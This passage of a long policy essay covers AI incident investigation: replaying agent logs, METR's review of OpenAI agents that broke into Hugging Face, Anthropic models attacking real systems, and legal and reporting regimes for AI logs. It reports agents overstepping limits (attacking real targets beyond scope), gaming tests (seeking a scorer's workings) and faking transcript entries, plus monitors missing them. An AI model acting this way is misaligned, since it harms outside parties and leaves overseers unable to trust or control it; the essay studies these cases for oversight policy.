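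Replay is the closest an investigator can get to an experiment, and it doesn't rely on the model's explanation of its own behaviour. Suppose the building firm wants to know why its agent demanded £4,200 from a customer who had paid. It takes the log up to the point just before the agent drafted the email and has the model write the email 100 times from there. If the false demand appears every time, it was not a chance result. The firm then changes the customer's row in the accounts data from unpaid to paid and runs another 100. If the demand disappears, the model was following the data, and the cause is that nobody had entered the payment. If the demand persists, the fault is in the model or its instructions.

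Rarer faults need more replays. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 2% one, the firm would need about 140 replays of each version. It must also have kept the rows the agent received, because the database will have changed by the time the customer complains.

Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from just before the model committed to its plan, and added evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. So the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation does not seem to have caused its behaviour, and reading the log could not have shown that.

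Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the model from taking its original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope made it stop 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in the log, and 40% of the time if the model had taken three more steps after it. The researchers suspect the model carried on partly because it had already started.

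In another incident, the same method pointed to a different cause. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. A third model had broken off its attack once it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most of the replays, so the reassuring outcome in the original log was not typical.

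Replays have limits because another Claude model had to simulate the outside systems, and the replays started midway, with the model's earlier misbehaviour already in the log. The results may also not carry over to other incidents. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on* (2026) covers Anthropic's review of a separate test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In that review, Anthropic found it very difficult to get Mythos 5 to stop its attack, even after telling the model it was dealing with real developers.

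### Asking the people who set the task

These tests had no user to call. The closest equivalent was whoever wrote the instructions and set up the exercise, who can explain what they intended, which the log may not show. One outside partner built all four exercises in which Claude attacked real systems, and none of the instructions stated which systems were in scope.

Sometimes the task an AI system was given explains most of what it did. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic had assigned it to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Police software or staff marked the tip as spam, and it went no further.

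The user of a deployed product is often the only person who knows what they wanted. The building firm can ask its employee about the eleven emails she approved, though she may not answer frankly. A developer usually can't ask her anything, because she is its customer's customer. Evidence on the reliability of users' accounts is mostly anecdotal. Users' examples helped Anthropic find the faults in Claude Code, but a user who was trying to misuse a model has a strong reason to lie about it.

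### Searching the training data

A developer also wants to know where a model learned the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face breach and found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting round a task's limits, and that this behaviour had become more common during one run. Serious cases of agents sharing information without permission also rose sharply.

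Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Examples of it appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment training reduced it on a separate test, which helps with fixing the problem but doesn't show what caused it.

A rising trend is a reasonable lead, but much else about the model also changes during training. Retraining the model without the suspect tasks and comparing the two versions would test the cause directly, but this would be very expensive for a frontier model. A deployer can't do any of this because it doesn't have the training data.

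### When OpenAI read its records

OpenAI had extensive records of the Hugging Face breach. It had the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and the messages they had left for each other on an improvised board inside one of its own services. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its security tools had also raised alerts.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
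| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests, and the next day linked them to Hugging Face |

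The agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the agents or who was running them, according to ElcomSoft, which sells forensic software. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI held the explanation for the breach, but for three days it was checking whether it was a victim.

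Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In June, staff had linked the alert to agents using the improvised board, so recording was not the main problem. But they had no rule to stop a run when agents in supposedly separate tests contacted each other. An airline would have the same trouble if it validated an exceedance that had no severity level. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the messages were.

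OpenAI also ran software that monitored models' reasoning, but had focused it on employees' coding work, not on research. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is judging its own software with hindsight, but the claim is consistent with how explicit the agents' reasoning was.

The delay was longer in the case of the Australian Medicare portal. The intrusion happened in June, and OpenAI did not recognise what its records contained until August, at least a month later. It told the government in September, after at least ten more days. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists the case among incidents that arose during training or evaluation.

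Anthropic took even longer to find an incident of its own, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real targets. The incident happened in January, and the company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set containing the incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

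Between 25 and 28 July, agents also went beyond the limits of tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of 122 runs, and most of the actions came from a single line of activity by Mythos 5. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute then searched older transcripts containing nearly four million messages for cases it had missed.

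Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events in October, during an outside evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. A site owner in that position has a record of the visits. Whoever ran the evaluation has the agents' instructions and reasoning, and the model's developer has the training data, so no organisation can trace the cause alone.

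### What METR could and could not establish

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. To check how complete the records were, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

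The team was less certain about motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to their test, and OpenAI's August report gives a similar account. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. The difference affects the remedy, because guarding the answers better would do little to stop agents that were after the scorer.

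The evidence on what triggered the agents' behavior is firmer. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Airlines look for causes this way too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes the general point that incident data in aviation and healthcare supports aggregate analysis as well as reviews of single cases.

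OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July and to seven agreed questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. The team could not question the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, and most omitted a small part of the agent's activity. Agents had faked entries in at least 7% of them, though all the fakes the team found were small tests.

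The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. The model made errors, including reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

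### Independent investigators and the access they need

A developer investigating its own model knows the most about it but also has the strongest motive to find a mild explanation. Anthropic's first account of its incidents was milder than its second. Haste and a trusting reading of the logs were enough to produce the milder account, without any dishonesty. An outside team would at least have had less reason to accept it.

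Outside teams that depend on an invitation also face pressure. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. But its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in future. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

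In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara recommends that the law require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses, and specify which data developers must preserve. Kara also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. The Associated Press reported that the research group Transluce found signs that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government site in May and June, but could not confidently link the agents to OpenAI.

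The Hugging Face investigation shows what access a team would need. It needs complete transcripts from before and after the incident, because a developer that chooses the dates can control which warnings the team sees. It also needs to run the model to do replays, see the training records, and talk to staff who can speak freely. The team needs enough time as well. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

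METR's agreement with Anthropic over the Claude incidents comes closer to this. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information.

Developers have fair objections to sharing this much. Transcripts reveal how they train models, and a model that has just broken into another company is risky to share. OpenAI had good reason to cut off access to its model, but doing so also removed the best means of testing why the model acted as it did. A developer could instead keep an encrypted copy for investigators to run on isolated machines under the developer's supervision.

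## Legal protection of the records and their use in lawsuits

Transcripts that help investigators find out why a model misbehaved would be just as useful to lawyers suing its developer. A company that expects to be sued may therefore keep less, or avoid looking closely at what it keeps. American airlines once had similar fears about their flight data. According to AVweb's *FOQA*, they worried that the FAA would use the data to punish them or their pilots, that the public would obtain it under freedom of information law, and that lawyers would demand it in civil suits. Congress and the FAA have dealt with the first two fears but have done little about the third.

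### What protects flight data

In 2001 only twelve American operators had a flight data monitoring programme, and airlines and pilots' unions said they would stop taking part unless the FAA wrote protection into its regulations. The agency first offered partial protection that still let it use the data to force an airline to fix a problem. Most commenters objected, and the FAA conceded (FAA, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program*, 2001). The resulting rule, 14 CFR 13.401, bars the agency from using an operator's flight data in any enforcement action against the operator or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

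The protection applies only if the operator follows a plan that the FAA has approved, sends the agency aggregate data, and reports each corrective action it takes. The FAA can withdraw approval if an operator ignores a danger shown in its own data, and data collected after that is not protected. The agency can also act on evidence from other sources. If the aggregate data shows steep approaches at one airport, the FAA can send inspectors there and penalise any violations they see.

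In the 1990s, FAA staff could not take flight data away from an airline's premises because the airlines feared that the public could then obtain it through a freedom of information request, according to the FAA's *14 CFR Part 193* (2022). A 1996 statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, addressed this by forbidding the agency to disclose voluntarily provided safety information if disclosure would discourage people from providing it. Part 193 of the FAA's regulations implements the statute, and FAA Order 8000.81 has applied it to flight data monitoring since 2003.

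Order 8000.81 covers data from individual flights, pilots' identities, an airline's aggregate figures and the corrections it reports. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) still allows the agency to publish summaries that name no airline or pilot, for example to warn others about a problem or explain a new rule. The agency may also release data to support enforcement against criminal or deliberate acts.

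These rules restrict the government, so they would not stop an airline from firing a captain over a 60-degree bank. The airline's agreement with the pilots' union protects the captain, mainly by leaving the captain's name with the gatekeeper.

### What happens after a crash

None of this clearly stops a passenger's lawyer from demanding the records. In American civil cases, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. A party can refuse if the documents are privileged, meaning the law protects them from disclosure even though they are relevant. Courts have disagreed about whether crew safety reports are privileged.

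In December 1995 an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The families' lawyers sought 23 documents from the airline's safety reporting programme, in which pilots described their own mistakes to a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA. Judge Marcus (1997), in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, declined to apply an existing privilege for companies' internal reviews, because American had shared the reports outside the company, but he recognised a new privilege for reports of this kind. He reasoned that pilots might not write them without one, in which case the evidence would not exist.

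The families' lawyers argued that pilots would keep reporting anyway, because a report could spare them an FAA penalty. They also proposed sealing the documents and removing the names. Marcus answered that pilots also reported hazards for which they faced no penalty, and that they would write less candidly if their words might be used in court, even without their names.

The lawyers' best argument was that airlines could hide every warning they had received, so nobody could prove they had known of a danger. Marcus thought serious errors would usually leave other records. But he acknowledged that earlier reports might show that American knew of hazards in navigating to Cali, so he made the privilege conditional. The families could still obtain the reports if they showed a specific need and had no other way to get the information.

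A later court took the opposite view in a case over the August 2006 crash of a Comair jet, which killed 49 people when the plane tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. Comair argued that its reporting programme would "wither and die" if it had to give crew reports to the families' lawyers. The FAA, the Air Line Pilots Association and Southwest Airlines also filed briefs warning of damage to the system, according to Claims Journal (2008).

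Judge Forester (2008), in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006*, rejected the argument. According to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), a law firm's summary, section 40123 concerns release to the general public and Part 193 expressly allows disclosure when a court orders it, so the plaintiffs could receive the reports under a confidentiality order. The court distinguished the Cali ruling because that ruling predated Part 193, and told Comair to take its policy argument to the FAA or Congress. Federal courts in Colorado and New York had reached similar conclusions in 2005 and 2007.

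Congress legislated again in 2012, adding a section to the U.S. Code, *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, that names both flight data monitoring and crew reports. But its central prohibition again restricts what the FAA may release to the public.

Recorded flight data probably has an even weaker claim to privilege than crew reports do. Marcus noted that the privilege for internal reviews usually covers opinions but not objective facts, and recorded values such as airspeed are facts. The possibility that a lawyer may read the data also doesn't change what a recorder captures. It might make the airline less forthcoming, though, because American programmes are voluntary and the airline could close its own.

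That has not happened on any large scale. The number of programmes rose from twelve in 2001 to 57 in 2026, despite the Lexington ruling. This growth is only indirect evidence, since the ruling concerned crew reports, and airlines may have responded by writing blander analyses. But it suggests operators will accept some risk of discovery if they are protected from the regulator and their data stays out of the newspapers.

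### The New York Times and ChatGPT's logs

An AI developer has much less protection, as a comparison with an approved American flight data programme shows.

| Who wants the records | Flight data | Logs from a consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Cannot use them for enforcement, with exceptions | No general promise of this kind |
| Public | The FAA must withhold what airlines volunteer | No comparable rule for logs given to an agency |
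| The company's own managers | A union agreement limits what they can do | The company's own privacy policy and general privacy law |
| Opposing lawyers | Courts differ, and often order production in confidence | Courts have ordered production in confidence |

The largest dispute over AI logs began with a copyright lawsuit rather than a safety incident. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that they had used its articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. In May 2024 the Times and other publishers asked for conversations related to their work. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search for them because it compresses old conversations and would have to decompress each one to read it.

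On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, so users could no longer assume that conversations they had deleted were gone. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reports that the order included temporary chats and API outputs that OpenAI normally kept for 30 days. OpenAI said that the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, and that its duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September.

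Meanwhile the parties negotiated over a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The parties then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI offered to search it for the publishers' articles and produce the matches. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant in this way, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

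In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not explained why the court's confidentiality order and the removal of those details would fail to protect its users. In December Wang refused to reconsider. She found that conversations reproducing articles supported the publishers' claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence because they showed what else people did with ChatGPT.

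OpenAI took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued that removing a name does not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private, and that the users had no chance to object (OpenAI, 2025). It also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's AI chats.

Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the conversations (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

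In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly destroying millions of chats and hiding its ability to search its data. They claim this ability came to light only when they questioned an OpenAI witness a second time (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026). They say OpenAI had searched samples of 10 million and 78 million chats while it was building the filter. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI as deception alleged*). In August it asked the court to reject penalties that could bar it from using the 20 million chats in its defence (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). By early November the court had not decided the main copyright questions (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included,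 against New York Times*, 2026).

If the publishers are right, OpenAI misled a court, and no protection for safety work should excuse that. But its engineers searched the logs to fix a fault, and that search became evidence against their employer. Another company's lawyers might therefore advise its engineers to search less, or at least to write down less about what they find.

### A user's own chats

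OpenAI told the court that the 20 million conversations included privileged material. Courts have not settled how much of what people type into a chatbot is legally privileged, and two federal rulings from February 2026 reached different results.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman facing fraud charges used Claude to work on his defence without his lawyers asking him to. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use the resulting documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including the authorities, so Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Rakoff left open whether the result would have been different if a lawyer had directed him to use Claude.

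In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff who was representing herself reveal how she had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. He relied on the rule that protects a party's preparations for a lawsuit. A party can lose that protection by showing the material to an opponent, but he regarded ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not count as disclosing the material to a person.

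The rulings differ partly because Warner was doing work a lawyer would otherwise have done for her. Neither ruling would help someone who tells a chatbot about a failing marriage or an illness. The US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for conversations with psychotherapists in 1996, because patients must be able to talk freely, but the same words typed into ChatGPT have no comparable protection.

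### Deaths in which the log is the main evidence

Keeping logs out of court would protect users' privacy, but it could also deprive their families of the evidence they need to sue. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint quotes at length from months of ChatGPT conversations they found on his phone. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened.

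OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed the couple's son to seek help more than 100 times and that the family's excerpts left out important context. Both sides depend on the same log. Without it, the parents would have had little evidence to show a court, and OpenAI would have lost its best answer to their claims.

In a second case, the victim had never used the chatbot. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI over her death. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. He had posted videos of some of the conversations online, but the estate said that OpenAI had declined to provide the full history, so it needed a court's help to see the rest.

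A family suing over a death involving a chatbot depends more heavily on the company's records than a passenger's family does on an airline's monitoring data. After a crash, public investigators recover the recorders and examine the wreckage. When a chatbot contributes to a death, the log may be the only record of what it told the person, and the company being sued may hold the only complete copy.

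### The incentive not to look

Suppose the company that makes the building firm's invoice agent has a 5% chance each year of being sued over a serious mistake. It expects a suit to cost it £500,000 if it didn't know the agent made such mistakes, and £2 million if its own monthly reports show that it knew. Suppose also that monitoring would halve the chance of a suit to 2.5%.

The expected loss is £25,000 a year without monitoring and £50,000 with it, even though the monitored agent harms half as many people. To break even, monitoring would have to cut the chance of a suit by three quarters, to 1.25%, not counting the cost of the monitoring team.

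Companies also have legal reasons to monitor their systems and keep the records. A court may find a company negligent for failing to look for an obvious danger. Once a company expects a lawsuit, American law generally requires it to keep relevant evidence, and a judge can punish it for deleting any. Records can also help the defence, as they did in OpenAI's answer to the Raine family's lawsuit. But these pressures are strongest after a company has had a serious incident, and monitoring matters most before one.

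Supporters of legal protection can therefore argue that it takes nothing from victims, because the analysis would not exist without that protection. Marcus accepted a version of this argument in the Cali case. The argument is much weaker for chat logs, because companies keep many of them anyway, to show users their past conversations and to detect abuse. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business. Protecting those logs would mainly deprive plaintiffs of existing evidence.

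Consent is also a problem, because a chatbot's users, unlike pilots, never negotiated the terms of monitoring. Shielding the logs from lawsuits would protect the developer against claims by its own users. But if every plaintiff could obtain them, the records of people who have no connection with the case would be exposed.

### Protecting the analysis but not the log

One compromise is to protect a monitoring team's conclusions but let courts use the underlying records. Accident investigation already works roughly this way. 49 U.S.C. 1154(b) bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. *Attempted Takeoff From Wrong Runway* (2007), the NTSB's report on the Lexington crash, includes a notice of this rule at the front. The families' lawyers had to rely on other evidence, and the investigators could write freely about causes.

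For an AI company, the protected part could include the team's severity ratings, its replays of an incident and its views on the cause. A court could still obtain the conversation, the tool calls and the model version. It could also obtain any automatic flag raised at the time, because the flag shows what the company's software detected before the harm. Under this rule, the invoice agent's maker would expect to lose £500,000 in a suit whether or not it had monitored. Monitoring would halve its expected loss, from £25,000 to £12,500.

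However, this saving comes at the expense of people with good claims. If the maker's analysts wrote in April that the agent was demanding money customers had already paid, and managers did nothing until December, a customer harmed in November has a strong reason to want the April report. Under Marcus's conditional privilege, a judge could read the report in private and release it if the customer had shown a specific need for it. The law could also end the protection when a company fails to correct a fault it has found, much as the FAA can withdraw approval from an airline.

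### Safe harbours for early reports

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from penalties if it meets set conditions. For example, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the agency from using confidential reports sent to NASA in enforcement actions, except for information about accidents or criminal offences. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that reported a near miss within, say, ten days of finding it, kept the logs and told the regulator what it had changed. It would not cover an event that had injured someone, or a company that reported a near miss only after a journalist contacted it.

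Regulators would have to be strict about what the promise covers. If one report excused everything connected with a fault, a company could report early and then fix the fault slowly. The FAA's approach avoids most of this problem because it bars only the use of the protected data and leaves inspectors free to find the same violation themselves. That works less well for AI because outsiders can seldom see a chatbot's mistakes, so a regulator that agreed not to use a developer's report might have too little other evidence to bring a case.

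The public may also be less willing to accept this bargain for AI. Responding to CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay on AI incident reporting, reader Justin Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, given the recent cases of agents escaping their tests. He also noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without waiting for a report. A promise that covers only near misses and leaves injured people free to sue might be easier to defend. American regulators also have less to offer than the FAA did, because no federal agency licenses general-purpose AI models, and a developer will not give much in return for relief from penalties it does not expect.

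### An independent holder

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who wrote the essay, once reported himself to NASA after mishearing a controller and briefly entering controlled airspace. He trusted the system because NASA had no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the result. No such body holds SAFE's records, and SAFE offers no immunity, so, as TinyFish points out, a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence its members preserve.

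An independent body for AI could hold copies of the logs connected with serious flagged events. A plaintiff like the Adams estate could then apply to that body for the logs instead of asking the company it intended to sue. A statute would need to set out who could obtain the logs and on what grounds, because otherwise any litigant could try to subpoena the whole collection. Storing the conversations of distressed people in one place would also make them a target for theft.

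A cheaper version leaves the logs with the developer and gives the holder only a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different code. The holder could not read the logs, but a court could later check whether the developer had altered or deleted any of them.

Users also need someone to represent them when a court considers ordering a company to hand over their conversations. In the New York Times case, OpenAI made the privacy arguments, but it also had its own reasons for keeping the logs from the publishers. A judge could appoint a lawyer for the users and let that lawyer examine a small sample of the conversations and propose a narrower search. In the New York Times case, the lawyer could have asked whether the court needed all 20 million conversations, or only the few hundred that matched the publishers' articles and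 some statistics about the rest.

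## Pooling findings and correcting the system

A court needs the records of one incident at one company. Airlines also have routines for the two steps needed to prevent the next incident, which are telling other companies what went wrong and changing the system that failed.

### How American airlines share what they find

Each of the 57 American operators with a flight data programme meets the FAA at least once a quarter. The operator presents its trends, without names, to its inspector. The inspector checks that the operator has made its corrections and that they worked. The FAA estimates that preparing the figures takes an operator 7.5 hours a quarter.

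Operators can also send data every month to a national pool, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). According to the FAA, the operators that contribute account for 99% of operations in US airspace. ASIAS collects several kinds of voluntary safety data, so it does not necessarily have recordings of 99% of flights. Operators approve anything drawn from their data before ASIAS releases it.

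Pooled flight data can reveal problems too rare for any one airline to notice. Suppose a confusing chart leads to a dangerously low approach on one flight in 100,000. An airline with 50,000 flights a year would see one such approach every two years on average, and would probably blame the crew. A pool of ten million flights would contain about 100, and an analyst could see that they all used the same chart.

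Airlines' figures can be added up only if each event is defined the same way. If one airline counts approaches more than 10 knots too fast and another counts those more than 15 knots too fast, the sum of their counts means very little. Analysts can avoid this problem by applying one limit to everyone's recorded speeds. To calculate rates, they also need the number of flights on which the event could have happened. An airline with 90 fast approaches in 3,000 has a rate of 30 per thousand, three times that of an airline with 200 in 20,000.

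An AI pool could use tasks as the denominator for error rates, but companies would first have to agree on what a task is. Suppose one maker of invoice agents reports 12 false payment demands in 40,000 tasks, and another reports 30 in 300,000. The first maker's reported error rate is three times the second's. But if the first counts a batch of eleven emails as one task, while the second counts each email separately, the first maker's 12 errors came from 440,000 emails, and its error rate per email is less than a third of the second's.

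Companies would also need to agree on what counts as an event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025.

### SAFE and the Frontier Model Forum

SAFE, the draft scheme for sharing reports of AI security incidents, would come closest to a pool that many companies could join. Staff at Nvidia, Cisco, Hugging Face and other companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance wrote it. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced it on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

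According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would give a member 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, unless security, the law or an investigation prevented it. Reports to the exchange would be confidential. Reviewers would look at the model, its safeguards and tools, the monitoring, the people operating it and the software suppliers.

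SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules for other companies to use. If one firm's agent logged in to a customer's system with a password it had found in an email, SAFE could write a rule that detects such logins, and a hundred other firms could run it over their own logs. The firms would then share a definition of the event, though the draft does not appear to include a request for their counts of detected events.

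As of early September 2026, the draft was still open for comment. It offered members no legal immunity, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance.

Both companies have a separate agreement with Google, Meta and others through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, members share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying capabilities under this agreement. The institute could not tell how much members use it.

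### Reporting laws

Governments have begun to require some reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) sets out their terms. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, and for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools.

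| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services | State leaders, some agencies and the federal government; the public gets a yearly anonymised summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has happened, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Department of Financial Services | Other government bodies, if the department chooses |
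| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | Foreign regulators, under confidentiality agreements |
| EU, high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days at most, and less if someone has died | The national authority where it happened | The European Commission |

The duty for high-risk systems will have little effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules for those systems begin to apply.

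*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. But its reports will contain very little evidence. A developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, SB 53 does not let the state demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The state also cannot pass a report to another developer whose model may have the same fault, although such sharing is the main purpose of a pool. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

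### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

In August 2026 Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

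SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights or alters them, and a person dies or is injured.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did far less damage. In the fourth kind, a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each part of that definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

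The first part is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In August, METR found that some had faked their records, which makes this part easier to satisfy. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks and had not planned for the agents to attack a real company.

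The last part is the hardest to meet. The deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and an attack with limited financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths. As Arnold and Llerena point out, an official would often need the details of an incident to decide whether it met this test, and the report is supposed to provide those details.

A developer could also object that SB 53 covers only incidents involving models above the computing threshold. LawAI found no public data showing whether OpenAI's main model in the attack was above it.

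OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack, although it is debatable whether the AI Act required this. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. According to LawAI, "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed a code of practice with similar wording, but neither is binding. OpenAI did not report its agents' intrusion into RubyGems, and has not said whether it reported the one into the Australian Medicare portal.

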